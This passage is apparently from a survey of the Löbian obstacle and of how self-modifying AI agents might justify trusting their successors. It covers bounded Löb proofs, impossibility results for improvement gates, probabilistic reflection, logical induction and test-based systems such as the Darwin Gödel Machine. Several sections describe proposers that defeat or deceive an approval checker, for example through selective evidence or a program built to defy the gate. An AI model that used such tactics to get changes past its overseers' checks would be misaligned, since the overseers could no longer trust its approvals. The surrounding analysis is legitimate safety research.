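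Pudlák (2020), in *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories*, also considers whether the parent could rely on a verified method for writing these proofs, even if they were short. T + Con(T) cannot verify any such method. It proves that the Π1 theorems of T are true, so if it also proved that T proves the bounded consistency of T + Con(T) for every n, it could prove its own consistency.

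Some stronger theories don't require such long proofs. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) shows that PA has polynomial-length proofs of bounded consistency for PA plus an axiom of "slow consistency", a weakened form of Con(PA) that PA still can't prove. An agent that uses PA could therefore approve some successors that prove more than it does, but only for proofs up to a fixed length.

A useful checker could run with a limit on proof length, and practical checkers already have limits of some sort. The designers would have to give the first agent a limit large enough for all the rewrites they expect, but they don't yet know how much of it each rewrite will use.

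### Löb's theorem for bounded proofs

The designers cannot avoid writing a new proof for each limit by giving every agent the same template, with the limit k left as a variable. A theorem in *Parametric Bounded Löb’s Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) shows why. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k. If T has a single proof that "for every k, if p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, then p(k)", then T proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. If the template were applied to a bad action, T would prove that the action is good.

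The proof follows Löb's but counts symbols:

1. Choose a smaller limit g(k) that grows faster than log k but much more slowly than k.
2. By a version of the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence ψ(k) equivalent to "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then p(k)".
3. Suppose ψ(k) has such a proof. T can then prove that it has one. This second proof is longer than the first, but for large k it is still much shorter than k.
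4. Combining the two proofs gives a proof of p(k) with fewer than k symbols, so p(k) holds by the assumption about T.
5. Steps 3 and 4 establish ψ(k) for all large k in one general proof.
6. Substituting a particular k into that proof adds only about log k symbols. So ψ(k) does have a proof of at most g(k) symbols, and p(k) follows.

Critch used the theorem to get cooperation between programs. FairBot reads its opponent's code and cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that the opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other once k is large enough, because it follows directly from their code that they cooperate if there is a short proof that they do. Each program's cooperation seems to depend on the other's, and Critch reports that all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he asked got the outcome wrong at first or gave an invalid argument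 for it.

Löb's theorem helps when finding a proof makes the conclusion true, as in the earlier game of quitting and continuing. But a proof that setting fire to the laboratory is a good idea doesn't make it one, so the theorem gives a parent no general reason to trust its successor's proofs.

Step 3 needs a limit on how much longer a proof becomes when it is described and checked within T. Critch thought it reasonable to expect growth in proportion to the original length, and his later work with Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell assumed this. In November 2026, Duclaux and colleagues proved for one system, PA with two extra symbols for the actions, that the new length is at most a polynomial of degree 16 in the original length. This is enough for Löb's argument because the proofs in step 3 start out not much longer than log k, and the 16th power of log k is far smaller than k when k is large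 enough.

k may have to be very large before the overhead stays below it. If the overhead were exactly the 16th power of the base-2 logarithm of k, k would need at least 33 digits, and no computer could store a proof that long. The true overhead may be far lower, since the theorem gives only an upper limit. Proving the theorem took about 96,000 of the project's 159,000 lines of Lean, most of which AI agents wrote.

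The project also found an error in an earlier example. A program called DIMCID looks for a proof that "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and defects if it finds one. Critch, Dennis and Russell had stated that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, but it defects against every opponent once its proof-length limit is large enough. If DIMCID found a proof, it would defect, and the conditional would be true because its first half would be false. A proof would therefore guarantee that the conditional is true, and the bounded theorem implies that DIMCID finds one. Someone designing an approval rule could easily make the same mistake.

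In *Math for AI Safety* (September 2026), Levine asks exactly how long the shortest proof of P can be, by Löb's theorem, if the shortest proof of □P → P has k symbols. In the twelve-line derivation, most of the extra length should come from line 11, where T has to prove that the proof it has just built is a proof. Duclaux and colleagues' result suggests that a polynomial bound is enough for their system. Levine wants the smallest possible bound, with explicit constants, and a definite value of k above which two FairBots cooperate. He suggests starting with a weak theory, where a computer could search for proofs and record the smallest k that works.

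### Willard's self-verifying theories

Another approach allows proofs of any length but weakens the arithmetic. Starting in the 1990s, the logician Dan Willard constructed consistent theories that prove their own consistency. Gödel's second theorem doesn't apply to them because they lack some of the arithmetic it requires.

Willard's theories take subtraction and division as their basic operations. They can state that z is the product of x and y, but they can't prove that every pair of numbers has a product. Multiplication matters because repeated squaring doubles the number of digits at each step, while repeated doubling adds only one binary digit. The usual proof of Gödel's theorem needs the faster growth of squaring to build codes for proofs about other proofs.

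How much arithmetic Willard's theories can keep depends on which proofs the consistency statement covers. Some of the theories prove that every two numbers have a sum, but they establish consistency only for "cut-free" proofs, which can't use lemmas and may be enormously longer than ordinary ones. To establish consistency for ordinary proofs, Willard also had to give up the claim that every two numbers have a sum. His theories can still include all the Π1 theorems of PA, rewritten in terms of the new operations.

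A parent needs the reflection principle, but Willard showed that his theories prove only an approximation of it. Even these theories cannot prove the full principle, by the following argument. Let G be a sentence equivalent to "G is not provable in T", and suppose T proves □G → G.

1. If G is provable, then G holds, by the supposition. But then G is not provable, because that is what G states.
2. T can carry out step 1, so it proves that G is not provable. This is equivalent to G, so T proves G.
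3. The proof of G is now a definite list of formulas. T can check it and so proves that G is provable, which contradicts step 2.

This argument assumes much less than Löb's. T only has to verify one explicit proof, not prove general facts about how proofs combine. Since G is Π1, T can't prove reflection even when it is restricted to Π1 sentences. Adding a consistency statement to PA gives Π1 reflection, but only because PA can prove that a proof of a false claim and a refutation of it combine into a contradiction. A theory that proves its own consistency only for cut-free proofs may be unable to prove that cut-free proofs combine this way.

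A checker for one of these theories would be easy to write but of little use for approving successors, because the parent would gain a proof of consistency and still lack line 4. The parent would also have trouble proving ordinary facts about programs, because proving that a computation always finishes often requires showing that large enough numbers exist.

### Ahrenbach's logics of belief

Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, studies logics in which □ means "the agent believes" or "the agent knows". In the standard logic of belief, an agent believes the logical consequences of its beliefs, never believes a contradiction, and believes that it believes whatever it believes. The last property, Axiom 4, has the same form as the third condition for Löb's theorem. Ahrenbach shows that such an agent becomes inconsistent if it can think about sentences that refer to its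 own beliefs. It believes that it has no contradictory beliefs, so it also believes "if I believe a contradiction, then the contradiction is true". By Löb's theorem, it then believes the contradiction.

Ahrenbach's solution drops Axiom 4, so the agent may believe something without believing that it believes it. His two logics replace the axiom with weaker requirements. In the first, an agent believes φ only if its beliefs leave open the possibility that it knows φ. In the second, an agent believes φ only if its knowledge leaves that possibility open.

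But both of Ahrenbach's logics keep the rule that whatever the agent knows is true, and both assume that the agent knows every theorem. These two assumptions lead to a contradiction if the logic allows self-referential sentences. Let G be "the agent does not know G". If the agent knew G, G would be true, so the agent would not know it. This proves that the agent doesn't know G, so G is a theorem and the agent does know it, which is a contradiction. Richard Montague published an argument of this kind in 1963, and it doesn't use Axiom 4. Ahrenbach's example of a situation where Löb's theorem fails contains no self-referential sentence, so it doesn't address the problem. He insists that a logic for humans or advanced AI must allow such sentences, but allowing them makes both of his logics inconsistent.

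This argument doesn't apply to the part of the logic that deals only with belief, because beliefs may be false. For the same reason, that part doesn't include the principle "if my successor believes φ, then φ", which a parent needs.

It would also be hard to build a proof checker on this logic. If "the agent believes φ" means that φ has a proof in a theory like PA, then the third condition is a theorem about proofs, and the designers can't leave it out. They would have to give belief some other meaning, with rules for how a machine comes to believe things, and Ahrenbach's axioms don't provide such rules.

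### Why no gate approves exactly the real improvements

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves a different impossibility result, which is easy to confuse with the Löbian obstacle. It shows that no automatic gate that always halts and either approves or rejects a proposed replacement for a program can approve all real improvements and nothing else.

In their simplest case, a program scores 1 if it outputs 1 when given the input 0, and otherwise scores 0. The current program, p, outputs 0 and so scores 0. The proposed replacement, q, contains a copy of the gate and can refer to its own code. Given the input 0, q asks the gate whether to replace p with q, and then does the opposite of what the gate would want:

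- If the gate approves, q outputs 0. It scores no better than p, so the gate has approved something that is not an improvement.
- If the gate rejects, q outputs 1. It scores higher than p, so the gate has rejected a real improvement.

Requiring the gate only to find one improvement in a list doesn't help, because the list can contain a candidate that outputs 0 if the gate chooses it and 1 otherwise. Letting the gate choose randomly doesn't help either, because an ordinary program could work through all the possible coin tosses and do whatever the random gate does most often. Keeping the gate's code secret makes q harder to write, but q still exists.

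Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their first theorem is close to Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that no program can decide, for all programs, any non-trivial question about what they compute. Their theorem applies whether a gate uses proofs, tests or learned judgements, and no choice of theory avoids it. The Löbian obstacle, however, depends on the theory, since an agent using ZFC plus reflection for ZFC can approve a successor that uses ZFC.

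The two results also rule out different things. The theorem about gates allows a gate that never approves a bad update and accepts every good update anyone is likely to propose. Its counterexample is a program designed to defy the gate. The Löbian obstacle affects ordinary successors, such as a copy of the agent with one line of code made faster.

Moser and colleagues also explain why a gate that requires proofs, like the one in a Gödel machine, must miss infinitely many improvements. Showing that q is better than p may require showing that p never halts, and no theory proves all the true statements of that kind. They describe this as a precise account of why such machines are conservative, but it explains only part of their conservatism. In the earlier numerical example, the agent knew exactly what its fallback action was worth and still couldn't approve the successor.

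In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) uses Rice's theorem to show that no algorithm can determine, for every system that is safe now, whether it will remain safe after its next self-modification. He concludes that only systems whose behaviour has stopped evolving can have lasting safety certificates. This conclusion is too strong, because Rice's theorem only rules out a method that works for every program, and designers can choose a program for which they have a proof. For example, Milawa's users can keep replacing its checker, and its designers proved that it will never print a false theorem, whichever checkers the users install.

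### What a time limit restores

A gate can be right every time if the score has a time limit. Moser and colleagues redefine the score so that a program gets 1 only if it outputs 1 within a fixed number of steps. The gate also limits how many candidates it tests and how long it waits for each to arrive. It runs every candidate for that many steps and chooses the first that scores higher than the current program. If any of these candidates is an improvement by this measure, the gate finds one.

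The defiant program now times out and scores 0. To do the opposite of what the gate decides, it has to run the gate first, and the gate takes longer than the time limit because it runs each candidate for the full limit.

This guarantee covers only the score with the time limit, and a series of approved changes can make the true score worse. In an example by Moser and colleagues, each new version answers one more task quickly but gets one more task wrong. Here is the example with six tasks.

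| Version | Correct and fast | Correct but too slow | Wrong | Score with time limit | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The gate approves all three changes, although none of the programs is trying to deceive it. Moser and colleagues suggest running an occasional test with a longer time limit, which would count the slow answers and reveal the decline. They leave open how quickly the true score could fall if the proposer knew when those tests would happen.

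## Replacing proof with probability or testing

An agent that requires proof will reject successors that most people would accept. In the earlier numerical example, it refused to build a successor worth 0.78 because it could not prove line 4 of the licensing derivation, the claim that the theorems of the successor's theory are true. Suppose the designers instead have the agent take the action with the higher expected utility, according to its own probabilities. If it gives line 4 a probability of 0.9999, it builds the successor instead of taking the fallback action.

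Doubt about the theory doesn't have to build up over many rewrites. If every successor uses ZFC, they all depend on the soundness of ZFC, so a 0.01% risk that ZFC is unsound stays at 0.01% however many rewrites there are.

Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. One reason is that confidence falls when an agent combines its beliefs. Suppose □φ means "φ has a probability above 0.9" instead of "φ is provable". An agent might assign 0.91 to φ and 0.91 to "if φ, then ψ", but only 0.82 to ψ. The second of the three conditions on □ then fails, and Löb's proof uses that condition twice.

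The designers still have to explain where the 0.9999 comes from. Standard probability theory gives every theorem a probability of 1, so an agent that followed it exactly would have to know every theorem. Soares concludes that a usable theory of uncertain reasoning about logic must weaken the standard rules. The agent also needs probabilities for statements about probabilities, because its successor will act on probabilities too, and this brings back self-reference.

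### A probability function that describes itself

Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász worked on this in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, a draft from a MIRI workshop. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) presented their result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem that arithmetic cannot define its own truth. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a forum post about the draft, described it as a new approach to building successors that trust as much mathematics as their parents.

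The construction starts with a theory of arithmetic and adds a symbol P, so that sentences can mention probabilities. Let prob(φ) be the probability that the agent actually gives to φ, and let P(φ) be the agent's own term for that number. The function prob must be coherent. It gives 1 to the theory's axioms and to logical truths, and prob(φ) always equals prob(φ and ψ) + prob(φ and not ψ). It must also satisfy a reflection principle, for all fractions a and b:

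If a < prob(φ) < b, then prob(a < P(φ) < b) = 1.

The agent therefore knows its own probabilities to any desired precision, but not exactly. This small imprecision prevents a paradox. Let G be a sentence equivalent to "P(G) < 1".

1. Suppose prob(G) were less than 1. Then some fraction b lies between prob(G) and 1, and by the reflection principle the agent is certain that P(G) < b. It is therefore certain of G, so prob(G) is 1 after all.
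2. So prob(G) = 1, and the agent is certain that P(G) < 1.
3. By the reflection principle, the agent is also certain that P(G) is above 0.9, above 0.99, and so on.

Lines 2 and 3 are compatible if P(G) falls short of 1 by less than every positive fraction, and the agent's theory does not rule this out. If the principle used ≤ instead of <, the agent would also be certain that P(G) = 1, which contradicts line 2.

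The four researchers used a fixed-point theorem to prove that a function with these properties exists. The proof gives no way to compute it.

*Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) considers a related principle for a theory S, "everything S proves has probability 1". The paper suggests that S could consistently include this principle about itself, even though it looks like a reflection principle, because a sentence can have probability 1 without being true. Much as with Weaver's assertibility, an agent could act on a sentence that has probability 1 when it can't establish that the sentence is true.

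### The button test again

*Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* shows that Christiano's logic fails the button test. The following version shows why requiring higher confidence doesn't help.

Suppose an endless line of agents all use the function prob. Let E(n) be the sentence "some agent at step n or later presses the button". The agent at step n waits if prob(E(n + 1)) is above a threshold, and otherwise presses the button. The threshold is 0.9 for the first agent, 0.99 for the second, 0.999 for the third, and so on. The agents' theory includes a description of this rule.

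1. E(n + 1) implies E(n), so prob(E(n)) can't rise as n increases.
2. Suppose prob(E(k)) were below 1 for some k, for example 0.95. By line 1, the probability would be 0.95 or less at every later step, and so below the threshold from some step onwards.
3. By the reflection principle, the agents would be certain of this. They would therefore be certain that one of those later agents presses the button, which would make prob(E(k)) equal to 1.
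4. So prob(E(n)) is 1 for every n. This is above every threshold, and every agent waits.

All the agents are certain that somebody will press the button, but nobody does. They are also certain, for each step, that the agent at that step will wait.

Most people would expect the probability that somebody ever presses to be the limit of the probabilities that somebody presses within 10 steps, 100 steps and so on, a requirement logicians call Gaifman's condition. In the example, the probability that somebody ever presses is 1 and the others are all 0, so no coherent function that obeys the reflection principle can satisfy the condition. Giving up the reflection principle instead creates a different problem. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) proves that arithmetic cannot define any probability function that meets all of Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir's conditions. Such a function gives probability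 1 to exactly the true sentences of arithmetic, so defining it would also define truth, which Tarski's theorem rules out. No program could compute such a function either.

Discounting should remove the worst behaviour, as a contributor to the forum discussion suggests. If pressing at each step is worth half as much as pressing at the step before, only presses at particular early steps matter much, and the agents correctly give each of those presses a probability of 0. The first agent therefore presses at once. But it acts well because it gives almost no weight to the distant future, where its beliefs are wrong.

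*Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* shows that if prob is coherent and obeys the original reflection principle, it must assign probability 0 to the statement that P is coherent and obeys a version of that principle. A parent that builds a successor with the same function is therefore certain that the successor lacks the properties the designers chose the function for. The proof-based agent is better off, because it only fails to prove that its theory is sound.

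### Self-trust in logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) replaces a single perfect probability function with estimates that improve over time. Its algorithm runs a kind of market in which a share in the sentence φ pays $1 if φ is true. The share's price on day n, written P_n(φ), serves as the probability of φ on that day. The algorithm sets prices so that no trading strategy that runs in polynomial time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

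The market assigns reasonable prices to paradoxical sentences. Suppose that, for each day n, a sentence states that its own price on day n is below 0.5. If the price were clearly below 0.5, the sentence would be true and traders would profit by buying it, whereas if the price were clearly above 0.5, the sentence would be false and they would profit by selling it. The prices therefore converge to 0.5.

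A logical inductor that starts from PA never becomes certain that PA is consistent. The probability it assigns to Con(PA) converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1. But the probability it assigns on day n to "PA has no proof of 0 = 1 with fewer than f(n) symbols" approaches 1 as n increases, for any computable function f, however fast it grows.

The property that matters most for building successors is self-trust. Let φ_n be the sentence under consideration on day n, p_n a probability, and f(n) some later day. The theorem states that

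E_n[1(φ_n) · Ind(P_f(n)(φ_n) > p_n)] ≳ p_n · E_n[Ind(P_f(n)(φ_n) > p_n)].

E_n is the expected value according to the prices on day n. 1(φ_n) is 1 if φ_n is true and 0 if it is false. Ind is 0 if the later price is no higher than p_n and 1 if it is clearly higher. It rises gradually in between, because a sudden jump would let paradoxical sentences cause problems. The sign ≳ means that any amount by which the left side falls short of the right side shrinks to zero as n grows.

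For example, suppose the inductor assigns probability 0.6 to its later price for φ being clearly above 0.9. The theorem requires it to give "φ is true and the later price is above 0.9" a probability of at least about 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 today. So if the inductor supposes that it will later be 90% confident of φ, it should treat φ as about 90% likely under that supposition. It can do this without knowing what reasoning will lead to that confidence, which is what the Vingean principle requires.

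The theorem only describes what happens as n grows, which removes most of its practical value. An agent that has to decide on day 1,000 whether to build a successor can't tell whether the shortfall is small by then. The theorem would still hold even if every decision in the first million years were wrong. Demski and colleagues note that a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, because it hasn't had time to make them consistent.

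The theorem also concerns later prices of the same algorithm, but a successor may run a different one. It covers only beliefs, but an agent must also estimate what would happen if it took an action that it may never take. Demski and colleagues report that logical induction does not yet support a satisfactory version of the decision theory they use.

Speed is another problem, though MIRI did not set out to solve it. One of Open Philanthropy's reviewers objected that an earlier MIRI algorithm of this kind, which searches through all possible proofs, would take exponential time. Soares answered that MIRI wanted an ideal standard for reasoning about computations, and that the existing ideals for learning from data could not be computed at all. For that purpose, a doubly exponential running time mattered mainly because it meant the algorithm was computable.

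### Whether an estimator can trust arguments it has not seen

A logical inductor learns from experience which kinds of sentences tend to be true. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) asks whether a program could instead weigh arguments that fall short of proof. Near one million, about one number in 14 is prime. If we treat "n is prime" and "n + 2 is prime" as unrelated, we expect both to be true for about one number in 190. But if n is prime, it is odd, so n + 2 is also odd and therefore more likely to be prime. A program given this argument should raise its estimate.

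A heuristic estimator would be a program that takes a quantity X and a set of such arguments and returns its best guess for X. It would resemble a proof checker, except that it would always give an answer and might change that answer when given another argument.

In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues consider what it would mean for such an estimator to trust itself. If a self-trusting estimator has not seen an argument that X is large, but has seen a good argument that one exists, it should already raise its estimate of X. A proof-based agent that learns only that a proof of φ exists can't conclude φ.

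Löb's theorem doesn't seem to rule this out. The estimator takes the existence of the argument as a reason to believe that X is large, but a further argument can override that reason. It doesn't have to assign a high probability to the conditional "if there is an argument that X is large, then X is large", which is the counterpart of □φ → φ.

Such an estimator might conclude that ZFC is consistent, using only ZFC's axioms and its trust in itself. ZFC proves that each finite set of its axioms is consistent, and it also proves that all these proofs exist. The estimator would infer that each finite set is almost certainly consistent, and then that all of them are. Any contradiction in ZFC would use only finitely many axioms, so ZFC would almost certainly be consistent. A proof-based agent cannot take this step from "each instance is provable" to "all instances are true".

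This proposal is only a sketch, because nobody has built an estimator with the required properties. Christiano and colleagues advise most readers to skip the part of the appendix that describes it. Even a working estimator would be a poor checker for an untrusted proposer. In one of their examples, X is the sum of three numbers, each either 1 or −1, and the estimator starts with a guess of 0. A proof that the first number is 1 raises the guess to 1. If the other two are both −1, the true sum is −1, so a valid proof has moved the guess further from the truth. A hostile proposer that knew all three numbers could reveal only the first and get a bad action approved. Yudkowsky was thinking of this kind of selective evidence when he wrote that the split between proposer and checker doesn't extend to probabilistic agents.

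### Tiling with expected utility

*Understanding Trust* (Demski et al., 2025, cited in later work as DHR25) examines when an expected-utility maximiser would want to change its own future choices. The agent follows Wei Dai's updateless decision theory. For each observation o, it chooses the action a with the highest expected utility, E(u | it does a after o), using its initial probabilities without updating them on o. A self-modification is an action that also fixes what the agent will do after some other observation.

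Their main theorem is that such an agent never strictly prefers a self-modification to the best ordinary action. It rests on five assumptions.

| Assumption | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Limited self-modification | Each self-modification fixes the response to exactly one other observation, and that response is not itself a self-modification |
| Fine-grained fairness | Fixing a later action in advance is worth exactly as much as choosing it freely at the time |
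| Faith in joint argmax | If the agent knows only that its later action will be the best one, it expects at least as much utility as if it knew which action that was |
| Action coordination | The later action that looks best by itself is also the best one to combine with the best present action |
| Knowledge of decision procedure | The agent is certain that it chooses by this rule |

Suppose that doing X now and X later is worth 0.8, doing X now and Y later is worth 0.3, and starting with Y is worth at most 0.6. A self-modification that does X now and fixes X for later is worth 0.8 by fairness, and no pair of actions is worth more. Faith in joint argmax means that the agent expects at least 0.8 from doing X now and leaving the later choice to a self that will pick the best action. Action coordination and knowledge of the decision procedure guarantee that its later self will do so. The agent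 therefore gains nothing by fixing the choice in advance.

The coordination assumption rules out some simple situations. Suppose someone asks the agent to choose red or green, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second round, and asks again. It gets $10 for choosing green twice, $5 for choosing red twice, and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other self to choose red, it will choose red too, even though it would do better by fixing both choices as green.

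In this theorem, the agent needs to know how well its later self will do but, unlike in the simpler theorems earlier in the paper, not what its later self will do. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it, and admit that this requirement almost violates the Vingean principle. They also assume that the agent can reason about its own expectations. The 2013 probability function could make such reasoning rigorous, but no computer could run it.

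The theorem also addresses a different problem from the proof-checking agent's. Demski's agent keeps its design because it sees no advantage in changing it. The proof-checking agent wants to build a faster or more capable successor and needs a reason to approve it. The theorem's model leaves no room for such an improvement, because the agent already chooses the best action by its own estimates.

### Tiling without knowing how well the later self will choose

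*Tiling Without Omniscience*, a 2026 extension, allows the agent to be wrong about its later self. If the agent in the example thinks there is a 10% chance that its later self will do Y, then leaving the choice open is worth 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75. It now prefers the self-modification by 0.05. The paper proves that if faith in joint argmax fails by at most ε, the agent's preference for self-modification is also at most ε. Errors in the coordination assumption and in the agent's knowledge of its own procedure simply add to this:

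value of self-modifying ≤ value of the best ordinary action + ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃.

The paper then shows that these errors shrink as the agent learns. It combines a version of logical induction with a "boundedly rational inductive agent", a model by Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer in which an agent tests claims about how much reward its options will bring. In round t, let g_t be the amount by which the agent's estimate for a self-modification exceeds its estimate for the best ordinary action, or 0 if it doesn't. The paper proves that the average of g_1, g_2, …, g_T approaches 0 as T grows.

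This version requires the agent's action after one observation to be statistically independent of its action after the other. It also requires that one present action is best whatever the later action is, and that the action with the highest true value is an ordinary one. The last assumption limits the theorem to cases where self-modification isn't the best choice, and in those cases the theorem shows that the agent learns not to overvalue self-modification.

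Another version drops all three requirements if the agent commits to exploring. It must try every combination of an ordinary present action and a later action infinitely often, though less and less frequently, and each combination must have a stable average reward. The agent never has to carry out an irreversible self-modification, because fairness lets it learn the value of doing so from the equivalent ordinary actions. But it does have to try all the ordinary actions, including any harmful ones, such as setting fire to the laboratory.

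An average that approaches 0 also allows serious errors. If g_t were 1 in rounds 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and 0 otherwise, the average would be only 0.004 after 1,000 rounds and would continue to approach 0. The agent would still make the worst possible misjudgement infinitely often. That may be tolerable for an agent that gets another chance each round, but one bad choice of successor could be permanent.

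The results cover only an agent that changes one of its own future choices and keeps the same system of estimates. The paper leaves open the case where the successor has its own inductor, whose estimates may differ from the parent's. That case is the closest counterpart to approving a successor with a new checker.

### Accepting successors on test results

Engineers who build self-improving systems today mostly use tests. The best-known such system is the Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025, which takes its name from Schmidhuber's design but drops the proofs. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) describes how it works and analyses its public logs.

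The system keeps an archive of coding agents. It picks a parent, favouring agents with high scores and few children, and usually picks a task that the parent failed. A language model reads the record of the failure and proposes an improvement to the parent's code, and a coding agent makes the change. The system then tests the child on 10 programming tasks and, if the child does well enough, on 50 or 60 more. It tests the strongest agents on 200 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems.

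The system replaces the target theorem, "this successor is at least as good as the fallback action", with a measured score on a sample of tasks. The best agent in the main run solved 50% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20% at the start. The best score was 39% when the original agent made all the edits instead of letting each agent edit itself, and 23% when the system kept no archive and always edited the latest working agent.

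He finds little sign that individual edits were well aimed. In 12 of the 145 cases that could be compared using the logs, the edit fixed the failure that prompted it. About 16 would be expected if the choice of failure made no difference. A typical edit in the main run fixed about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6. He then simulated the runs with edits that were neutral on average, keeping the better results as the real system does. The median best scores in the simulations were 51%, 44% and 24%, close to the real ones. Selecting among many roughly random changes is therefore enough to explain the progress, though other causes may have contributed.

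The machine's designers attribute its lead over the version with a fixed editor to improvements that build on one another. He finds no evidence that better agents made better edits, although agents that edited themselves produced a working child more often.

When a tester picks the agent with the highest score, that score also tends to overestimate the agent's ability. Suppose 20 equally good agents each have a 50% chance of solving any task, and a tester gives each of them 60 tasks. The best of the 20 will score about 62% on average. Retesting the winner on tasks that weren't used to choose it would reveal the overestimate.

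Small losses can also add up when each successor only has to be "not measurably worse" than the one before. Ganesan's fixed kernel, for example, tolerates a drop of up to 0.03 in each score. If a system with such a rule compares each version only with the one before, ten accepted changes could lower a score by 0.3. A chain of proofs that each successor is at least as good as the one before avoids this if the theory is sound, because the last agent must then be at least as good as the first.

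### What a benchmark can't certify

A successor that will build further successors needs a good rule for accepting them, and a coding benchmark doesn't measure this. Two successors with identical coding skills would get the same benchmark score today even if one accepts a new version only when its test scores hold up and the other will accept any version once a certain date has passed.

The Darwin Gödel Machine avoids this problem because the agents do not control the scoring or the archive, which act much like a fixed kernel. The Huxley–Gödel Machine, a later system of the same type, evaluates an agent partly by its descendants' scores. This comes closer to measuring whether the agent is a good starting point for further changes, but it can only count existing descendants, and the agents still cannot rewrite the acceptance rule.

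Testers could examine an acceptance rule directly by giving it bad proposals. If it rejected 1,000 out of 1,000, they could be 95% confident that its error rate was below about 0.3% for proposals of that kind. A successor that later received 10,000 bad proposals might still accept up to 30 of them. The later proposals would also differ in kind from the tested ones, since they would come from more capable proposers, perhaps ones searching for the rule's mistakes. No sample of tests can establish line 3 of the licensing derivation, because that line holds for any proposer.

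Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, describe a design that passed its test for the wrong reason. Researchers used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit to produce a regular signal. The winning design used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. It passed in that laboratory but presumably would have failed in a room without computers. Soares and Fallenstein argue that even extensive testing is not enough when the stakes are high, and that designers also need to understand why a system should work outside the tests.

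He's own experiments with small language models are modest in scale but consistent with this. Showing one model a specific failure made it 20 percentage points more likely to fix that failure than showing it a different failure of the same type. But fixing the failure did not reliably improve the model's results on new questions.

### The dispute over relevance

The Löbian obstacle may never affect real AI systems if they rely on probabilities and tests. Several reviewers in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) held this view. One agreed with Christiano in doubting that the obstacle was important, and expected it not to arise for probabilistic reasoners who use the same kinds of evidence about their own reliability that humans use. This reviewer allowed that people could reasonably disagree. Another expected future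 agents to use logic where it helped, without basing everything they did on proving theorems.

Soares accepted much of the first reviewer's view and noted that humans manage to trust themselves most of the time. He wrote that MIRI aimed to turn that intuition into mathematics. He disagreed with the second reviewer, arguing that a heuristic that approximates something unworkable probably won't work very well either, and that self-referential arguments like Gödel's are not limited to systems based on logic.

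The first reviewer was right that Löb's theorem itself does not stop such a reasoner. An agent that is 99.99% sure of its theory can approve a successor that uses the same theory, and a logical inductor comes to trust its later beliefs. Using probabilities is not enough by itself, since agents that rely on the 2013 probability function can put off acting forever. But that function doesn't learn from evidence about its own reliability, so it is not the kind of reasoner the reviewer described.

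Evidence of reliability is hardest to get for the decision to approve a successor. An agent may have made a million ordinary predictions and can check how many came true. It will have built far fewer successors, and the next one will have new code and no track record. Human self-trust is only a partial guide, because people do not replace their own way of reasoning and then rely on the replacement to replace itself in turn.

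Soares's claim about heuristics is too general, and *Logical Induction*, which he co-wrote, contains a counterexample. Because of sentences like G, no reasoner can have coherent probabilities and know all of them exactly. A logical inductor approximates this impossible ideal and still behaves sensibly, with probabilities for paradoxical sentences that settle near the threshold. Proof checkers with a length limit are another counterexample, since a parent can approve some successors that use its own theory if their proofs are short enough.

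His narrower point about self-reference is correct. The defiant program that Moser and colleagues describe defeats both test-based and proof-based gates, but only because someone designed it to. The evidence so far suggests that moving from proof to probability removes the obstacle to ordinary improvements but not the danger from proposers that try to deceive the checker.

The success of the Darwin Gödel Machine is only weak evidence for or against replacing proof with testing. It improved without any theory of self-trust, but its agents never had to decide whether to trust a successor's judgement about further successors.

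Soares and the reviewers agreed that people probably won't have a thorough understanding of how the first smarter-than-human systems reason. He suspected that the real disagreement was about how hard it would be to make such systems safe without that understanding, and whether basic research could change which kind of system came first. He thought safety would be harder to achieve than the reviewers did, and was more hopeful about the research.
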